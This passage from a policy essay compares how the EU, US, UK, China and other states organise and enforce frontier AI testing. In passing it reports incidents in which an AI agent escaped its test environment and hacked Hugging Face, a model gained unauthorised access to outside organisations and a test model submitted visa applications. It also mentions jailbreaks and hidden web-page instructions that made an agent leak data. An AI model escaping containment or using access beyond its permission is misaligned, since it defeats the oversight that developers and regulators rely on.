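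Relying on this outside help makes the Office less self-sufficient than its legal powers suggest. A contractor can build a good biology test that the Office could not have built alone, but officials still have to specify the test, recognise a flawed result and defend their conclusion against a company that knows the model far better. The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

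### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, thought misleading. He had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

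Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to a journalist that week. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Someone with technical knowledge would have to judge the answers.

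Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but that others had not because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. This is some of the best evidence so far for legal powers, since dozens of companies had not given the Commission what it wanted when it asked informally. But an honest answer about copyright could help someone sue the company, so these cases may reveal little about how developers respond to questions about safety.

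A company that ignores a request is not necessarily fined immediately. Euractiv reported that the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a penalty if it ignores that one too.

In October Virkkunen disclosed more at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster Euronews, describes the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI reported to the EU under the Act. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin (security, external evaluation and monitoring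 of use) closely match those she gave in August, so she may have been describing the same letters rather than a new round.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The doubt, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the law applies to models that escape from testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" is an exception, but the drafters had in mind planned trials, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, rather than an agent that breaks out of a laboratory. The argument for coverage is that Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents and secure their models, and these duties would be much weaker if they began only at release. A company that wanted to resist a request could take this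 dispute to court.

Virkkunen has also had to rely on persuasion because the Act does not make a model's release conditional on her approval. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that she was urging AI companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. The enforcement steps that had become public by early December were all requests for information, so the Commission had not yet publicly used its powers to evaluate a model, order measures or impose fines.

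### National authorities

Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the AI products built on them, such as software that screens job applicants. Each member state had to appoint at least two authorities by 2 August 2025, one to check products on the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify them.

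Many countries missed that deadline. Spain had founded a dedicated supervisory agency in 2023, before the others acted. Denmark passed a law naming its authorities in May 2025, and in September Italy passed one that gave the job to its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies. The German government chose to build on its regulator for telecoms and energy networks, and Ireland decided to spread the work across many sector regulators.

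The pressure to catch up eased in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the rules on high-risk AI products from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. According to Lawfare, the proposal did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Gaps in the national system therefore don't prevent the AI Office from questioning OpenAI, but they do weaken the follow-up. If the Office finds a flaw in a model, national authorities have to find out which hospitals and employers in their country use products that depend on it. An authority that cannot get information about a product's underlying model from the model's developer can ask the Office to obtain it.

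### Three proposals for an American regulator

By early December 2026 members of the US Congress had proposed three plans for a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses the US centre for model testing. None of the plans has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, which would all set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

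The FRONTIER Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who wrote the original version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the revised bill. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

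| | Who would evaluate | Who could block a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The AI Office, or experts appointed by the Commission | The Commission | After an investigation; no approval needed before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | When it judges a model dangerous; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, by withholding approval | Before every release of an advanced model |
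| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Before a model's internal or external use; emergency orders at other times |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a regulator with its own technical staff. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards before a company used them internally or sold them. Testing before internal use matters because the agent that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so a check before public release would have come too late. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception". Maloy put more weight on clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

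The draft would also let the US centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. This power would be very hard to use without in-house expertise. Officials would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily game, and would have to apply it to models that only the developer had seen.

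The MONITOR Act has the strictest sales requirement, since no advanced model could be sold without permission, but private organisations would supply the evidence for that decision. Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He favoured placing independent monitors inside AI companies. A government that grants licences based on other people's tests still needs enough expertise to reject bad tests.

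The Institute for Security and Technology questioned whether private testing was worthwhile. It argued that because there were only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The argument weakens as the number of developers grows, and it assumes that the government can recruit the testers.

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The office that would implement that version was also weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary in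 charge without the Senate confirmation that the department's other Under Secretaries need. The July text did not mention the existing US centre, so it left open whether the government's experienced testers would work for the new regulator.

### Is a regulator too slow?

The main objection to this model is that law moves too slowly for AI. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two years later. UK AISI, which needed no statute, started work far sooner. Formal powers also bring in lawyers, and each step of a case adds a deadline or a right to respond.

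The European Commission replies that its AI Office turns to formal requests, evaluations and fines only when dialogue with developers is not enough. The Office's first choice is "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss risk assessments and safeguards directly with developers. It began these talks during the year before its enforcement powers took effect and said they would continue or intensify afterwards.

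This is a good answer for routine supervision. Dialogue can move as fast as the British institute's conversations with developers, and the company knows that refusing to talk has consequences. Most of the two-year delay also came from getting started, and the EU will not have to repeat that for the next model.

The reply is less convincing for emergencies. The two incidents took place in the summer, and by mid-October the only public evidence of a response was a set of questions. An investigation into a past incident can reasonably take months, but if a model were still causing harm, the Commission would have to rely on the urgency exception in the product-safety rules, which nobody has yet tried on a frontier model. It might first have to establish that the Act covers models in testing.

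Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If open-weight models kept catching up at the pace UK AISI found, a dangerous cyber skill that only the best closed models had when the bill passed could be free to download about a year before the government's regular tests began.

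## Testing directed by security agencies and the head of government

In 2026 the United States gave its intelligence and cyber-defence agencies a leading role in evaluating frontier models, and moved decisions about the results closer to the President. Britain has moved partly in the same direction. Its institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since July, but it is not a security service and still publishes much of its work.

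One argument for this arrangement is that the worst outcomes evaluators look for involve weapons and cyberattacks, and governments keep much of what they know about both secret. To judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would help someone, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at, and governments have good reason not to publish that. Similarly, a civilian evaluator can count how many practice networks a model breaks into, but it may take an intelligence agency to know whether foreign hackers can already do as much, or whether the model has found a flaw that a hostile state is using.

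Supporters also argue that this arrangement allows a faster response. A president can telephone a developer's chief executive, warn banks and power companies, and order government departments to repair their own software on the same day. No research institute or regulator controls all of those responses.

The centre of government can also collect information in confidence. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, point out that developers don't always disclose what their internal models can do, so the government can't be sure how capable the most advanced models are. They propose a quarterly survey of developers, whose answers could stay confidential, under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Another section of the law lets the president bring competitors into voluntary agreements and gives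 participants a defence against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to set conditions under which none of them would release a model with a particular capability. The attorney general would first have to consult the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no option less harmful to competition would work.

### How the US centre changed

The American testing body started out in a standards agency, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops methods of measurement and does not regulate companies. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute there in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

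Its purpose changed too. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of work for the centre:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The first two treat AI as an industry to promote, and none mentions safety. The centre's daily work changed less. It kept testing models, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed agreements in 2024, renegotiated theirs to fit the centre's new instructions.

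The centre's latest name has little to do with its work. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre's name changed to match. Superintelligence usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but the centre tests ordinary commercial models. NIST describes it on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing.

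### The order of 2 June 2026

That description is hard to reconcile with the executive order Trump had signed in June, which put other agencies in charge of the most sensitive tests. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn toward caution after the administration had left developers relatively free.

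The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), names three lead bodies: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The order gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They had to consult the White House, partly through the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order does not name the US centre.

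The director of the NSA decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The scheme then works in stages:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

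The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also found that the draft left the Commerce Secretary out of its chain of consultation. Trump at first refused to sign, fearing that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

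Every stage depends on the developer's consent, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, is subtitled "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". It describes the classified tests and the review period before release as a significant new system, even though companies can decline to take part.

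Later events support that reading. No law obliged developers to keep new models from UK AISI in September, yet a request from the White House was enough to interrupt its access. The clause against licensing also limits only one section of one order. The Commerce Department used a different power when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described as "effectively creating a licensing regime". A developer considering whether to refuse a White House request has to take such powers into account. These powers are an advantage over the British arrangement, but they also mean that a company cannot look up in advance what will happen if it refuses.

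The order has two gaps that would matter even if every developer cooperated. First, the tests that decide whether a model is covered measure only its cyber capabilities, so they could miss a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. Second, the 30 days of government access come just before a model goes to outside partners. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, when a developer might not yet have offered the government access. The survey that Frazier and Rozenshtein propose would, in principle, reach such models earlier.

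The order is stronger on defence. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also told CISA to issue binding cyber defence directives to civilian federal agencies. If a new model proves good at finding a certain kind of flaw, the government can start fixing its own systems while the model is still under review. UK AISI can only recommend such fixes. Staffing is the weak point. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that budget cuts had already reduced CISA's workforce by about a third.

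### The National Cyber Director and the Super Intelligence Force

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the President on cyber policy. The June order gives him a right to be consulted but no authority over developers. His influence over the US centre grew by other means. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, to manage the centre jointly with the department. According to the same report, three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the two men. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with Commerce.

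Coordination was also poor outside Commerce. In June, Axios described a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A crisis needs one person who can decide, and placing testing near the President does not by itself settle who that is, because several officials with access to him may each believe they are in charge.

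Trump responded with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its other head, and two more officials, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, also help lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among the members. Ferguson's presence could be useful because the attorney general would have to consult him before developers made a protected agreement under the Defense Production Act.

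The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force had commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The study could fill the first gap in the June order, which provides for testing only cyber capabilities.

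Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the White House accord, a set of pledges that AI chief executives signed in September and that Trump has called "morally binding". Vance used the launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

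The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) noted that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so the warning rested on the President's influence over the companies.

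| Body | What it may do | Limits on its power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, in NIST | Test models before and after release; develop methods | Developers choose whether to sign an agreement |
| NSA director | Decide which models count as covered frontier models | Developers choose whether to submit a model |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Build the classified cyber tests and design the access scheme | Developers choose whether to give access, for up to 30 days |
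| CISA alone | Issue binding directives on cyber defence | The directives apply to civilian federal agencies, not developers |
| National Cyber Director | Advise on the tests; help run the working group on the accord | No authority over developers under the order |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies, commission studies, set up incident reporting | The accord is a pledge |

### Writing the centre into law

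All of these arrangements come from the executive branch, and a president can undo them as quickly as he made them. Jay Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the US centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

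The centre manages the voluntary agreements with developers, tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks, but no statute gives it these tasks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would help protect the centre from political pressure and might help it recruit, since people are more willing to join a body that the next administration cannot easily abolish. Congress would be solving a problem that UK AISI still has, since ministers can remake that institute at will. Apart from these changes, the centre would do much the same work with a slightly larger budget, and developers would still decide whether to give it access to their models.

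The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, either for another office in the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within it. The study would also consider whether the centre needs more powers and money. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have moved the centre out of NIST straight away and had it license the private organisations that audit developers. Companies would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its advice.

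Transformer reported that some members of Congress had considered moving testing out of the Department of Commerce altogether, to the Department of Energy, War (the administration's name for Defense) or State. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with a tester's duty to report that a profitable product is dangerous. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. War has expertise in military uses, and State in international diplomacy.

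Each of these placements would create its own conflict of interest. A military department wants to use powerful models as well as test them, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has openly expressed disdain for Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the centre would have to judge fairly. The State Department could find a test result about a foreign model inconvenient during negotiations. NIST has the advantage of neither buying weapons nor conducting diplomacy, and companies are used to working with it on technical questions.

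Moving the centre might also change less than supporters hope. The centre had tested the Anthropic models shortly before the government took them offline, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on that decision, and noted that nobody in government or industry has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Congress could create such a duty wherever the centre is housed, for example by requiring officials to obtain its assessment before they restrict a model and to explain in writing any decision that departs from it.

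### Classified or published tests

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) did not oppose the NSA's new role. He called its cyber expertise critical, and acknowledged that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with the data used to train models. He asked the two officials to let the centre work alongside the security agencies and publish its research as far as possible.

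Budd argued that open findings help everyone who tests models. Developers already work with outside researchers and benchmarking groups, who can build on each published evaluation. He also thought publication served American interests abroad. The centre had compared leading Chinese models with American ones and described security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so that businesses could avoid them.

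Another reason for scientists to want publication is that tests are often wrong or soon out of date. Because RAND published both of its studies of novice attackers, anyone could see that the second had made the first out of date within weeks. If both had been classified, only a few people with security clearance could have pointed this out. Similarly, other evaluators now know to look for cheating in their own results because UK AISI published its finding about it.

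Secrecy also keeps people out of the field. University researchers cannot improve government tests they cannot see, and many of the best specialists are foreign citizens who would struggle to get clearance. Frazier and Rozenshtein want both confidential surveys of developers and more government spending on open research. They cite a public programme that provides academics with computing power and data, and that supported more than 600 research and education projects in two years.

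The argument against publishing evaluations is that attackers can use them. If a report quotes a prompt that defeated a model's safeguards, anyone can reuse it. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons has to identify the hardest steps, and that information is itself dangerous. Criminals can use even a plain table of scores to choose which product to try first. Publication can also spoil a test. If a developer trains a model on the published questions, deliberately or by accident, the model's next score will overstate its skill or safety. A company may also show testers more if it knows that its weaknesses will not be published.

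These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but they do not justify keeping every result secret. Attackers could learn from UK AISI's Zero Energy result how capable OpenAI's latest models were, but not how to remove the safeguards. Defenders also urgently needed to know how capable the models were. The US centre has kept publishing general methods. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. But a hospital or a member of Congress cannot learn from methods alone how a particular model performed, and the centre had still not resumed its reports in November, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

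The case for secrecy is especially weak for open-weight models like DeepSeek's. Attackers can download and test these models themselves, so a government that withholds its test results mainly hides them from businesses deciding whether to use the models. The case is stronger for an unreleased closed model, but only for a while. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Governments could do the same with a model's weaknesses, publishing after a fixed delay and leaving out details that would still help someone build a weapon.

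The June order sets no such timetable. It says agencies should share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd took this to mean that the NSA director decides when to share them, but the wording may let the director decide only which models are covered. Either way, outside scientists have no right to see the results, even after the model is on sale.

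## Building on existing laboratories and sector regulators

Some officials and researchers would rather have national laboratories and existing regulators test AI than create a new central body. The laboratories have long handled nuclear secrets and tested computer security, and the regulators already supervise hospitals, banks and telephone networks.

Part of their case is that a new body has to hire staff, find computing power and obtain security clearances before it can run its most sensitive tests. The American nuclear laboratories already had the kind of secure facility that UK AISI lacked when it paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, these laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 to find out whether they could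 contribute to the spread of nuclear or radiological weapons. The laboratories and the agency have also worked with Anthropic on classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations for nuclear risks, and are sharing the method with other developers. A new institute would have struggled to hire the weapons scientists who can tell which answers are dangerous.

Regulators know the settings in which AI does harm. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), gave an example at a parliamentary hearing in February, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63 per cent of the cases the person had not left for good. Some might have come home over the land border from Ireland, and others might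 never have taken their flight. A laboratory could have tested the software thoroughly and still missed this error, because the fault lay in the travel data, but someone who knew how families in Northern Ireland travel might have spotted it.

A separate institute may also duplicate existing work, as Araujo, Fort and Guest acknowledged. According to *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), they argued that some overlap is acceptable because multilateral organisations are often too slow for AI. That argument is weak where a national laboratory already has scientists and equipment.

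### China's filing system

China is the main example of a state that regulates AI with the help of existing laboratories. Under rules issued in July 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024 to work out what this involves for a public chatbot:

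1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It then makes a second, harder filing. It tests the model itself and submits a report, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. It gives provincial officials test accounts so that they can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had hired outside agencies to run these tests, but Bit Wise could not find out which.
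4. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

The procedure kept changing, and the lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted. Some said provincial offices ran the tests, while others said these offices only passed documents to the central CAC. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies still had to make both filings that year, the first with the central CAC and the second with its provincial office.

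Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld their acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. By August 2024 companies had completed the filing for 190 models. The government does not publish failures, and one lawyer thought it was almost impossible to fail, since a company can keep adjusting its model and trying again. The CAC can therefore keep a chatbot off the market until the testers are satisfied, a power UK AISI does not have. The EU AI Office can restrict a model only after an investigation.

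### The committees and laboratories behind the filing

The CAC can rely on TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, to write the tests. It oversees the committee, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of the committee's requirements, sets out the assessment a company must carry out and report when it files. China issued a national standard on the same subject in April 2025. In a note to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the American research centre CSET questioned whether officials could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing so fiercely and updating their models so quickly.

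Standards also give the CAC a way to influence companies without new laws. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how, after issuing rules on generative AI, the regulator held back from further binding rules and relied on TC260's yearly updates to a framework of AI risks and recommended safeguards. Version 3.0 appeared in September 2026.

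People from the laboratories help to run the committee. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists vice-chairs from the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute, a state centre for evaluating information security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. China could bring this experience together without hiring anyone. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called on it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

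CAICT also tests models, and in February 2026 it expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as AI agents and uses in sectors such as energy and finance. The published results are much narrower. The first results of the year covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and CAICT has historically not named the companies in its results, so a hospital choosing a model could learn little from them.

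The filing was designed mainly to control what chatbots say. The 2023 rules require their output to reflect "core socialist values", and all of Bit Wise's sources expected officials to concentrate on content. A model could pass by avoiding forbidden political statements and still be good at breaking into computer networks. Companies also have to file based on whether they offer a public service, regardless of how dangerous a model's capabilities are, so testers might never see a powerful model that a company used only internally.

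China's response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly there in early 2026, shows that existing bodies can act quickly. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the cyber emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and a week later the state security ministry published a safety manual for users. TC260 then drafted a guide that covered everything from installation to removal. Each body did work it already knew how to do. However, the risks were mostly familiar, such as malicious plugins and leaked data, and no agency had to decide whether a new model was too dangerous to release.

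It is unclear who would make that decision. The Asia Society concludes that China still lacks a frontier-risk evaluator with clear authority. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the US, where the people who know how to test models are often not the people with the authority to make decisions. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, found a related gap in China's ability to assess open-source models and track their spread. Although China already has many capable laboratories, they proposed a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source models that would bring together industry, safety experts and regulators.

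### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, but its representatives have called it China's version of an AI safety institute. It launched in February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that CnAISDA's Chinese name literally means "network", and that its official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

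CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found few signs that it would test models or set rules at home. Its leaders credibly claimed to have the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear. Singer and colleagues thought that organizing CnAISDA as a network suited the government because it did not have to choose a single national champion. Its members keep their own staff and projects, and several, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluate models themselves.

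This division of labour was still visible in July 2026, when CnAISDA organised a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants and its members provided the scientific work. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) records that the computer scientist Andrew Yao presented evaluation methods developed by a team at Tsinghua, and that a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scheme for grading AI safety.

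CnAISDA's diplomatic role may shrink. Geopolitechs predicted that a planned world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. CnAISDA held its workshop two days later and promised to continue its research and international exchanges, so the prediction had not yet come true.

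### Korea, France, Japan and Canada

Other governments have attached AI testing to existing institutes without giving it to a regulator like the CAC.

South Korea set up its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, came into force in January 2026. The science ministry enforces the duties the Act places on companies, while the institute does research. Supporters of UK AISI favour a similar separation, but Korea, unlike the UK, has passed the law.

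France announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a team of government data scientists who already helped regulators study online platforms. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security coordinates the work with the economy ministry. Each partner contributes a different part of an evaluation. The measurement laboratory, for instance, has long experience of making a test give the same result in different places.

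Japan housed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency in early 2024, and several government departments share responsibility for the work, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*. Japan has since passed a law to promote AI, and in March 2026 the government updated its AI guidelines for business. Canada announced an institute in April 2024 with C$50 million in funding. The institute funds independent research through CIFAR, an existing research organisation, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses.

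A host institution can provide buildings, equipment and a payroll from the first day, but it cannot ensure good testing. Developing tests that work on the newest models is harder for a government than choosing a home for an institute. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking whether companies comply.

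### British regulators and shared principles

By 2022 the UK government had decided to have existing regulators supervise the uses of AI rather than regulate the technology directly, according to GovAI's *From Turing to Tomorrow*. A white paper the following year gave the regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The principles had no legal force of their own. A medicines regulator would interpret fairness for diagnostic software, and a financial regulator for loans. Ellie Sweet, then a senior official for AI regulation, told an OMFIF seminar that it was "better to have our existing expert regulators interpret and apply those principles" than to set up a whole new framework.

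Ofcom, the communications regulator, shows how an existing regulator with money and specialists can oversee AI. It regulates results rather than technologies, so a telecoms company can use AI without asking permission but must still keep its network secure. Ofcom (2026) describes a laboratory in which its staff examine online safety tools. They tested how far someone could remove common watermarks, the hidden marks that identify an image as AI-generated. Ofcom then used its own research on deepfakes to help draft a code of practice on fraudulent advertising.

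Ofcom also depends on others for knowledge of frontier models. When Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, Ofcom worked with UK AISI and the NCSC to update communications companies on the risks. The institute knew what the model could do, while Ofcom had legal powers over the security of the networks and knew which companies ran them. This is a good argument for having both kinds of body rather than replacing the institute with Ofcom.

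### Models that belong to no sector

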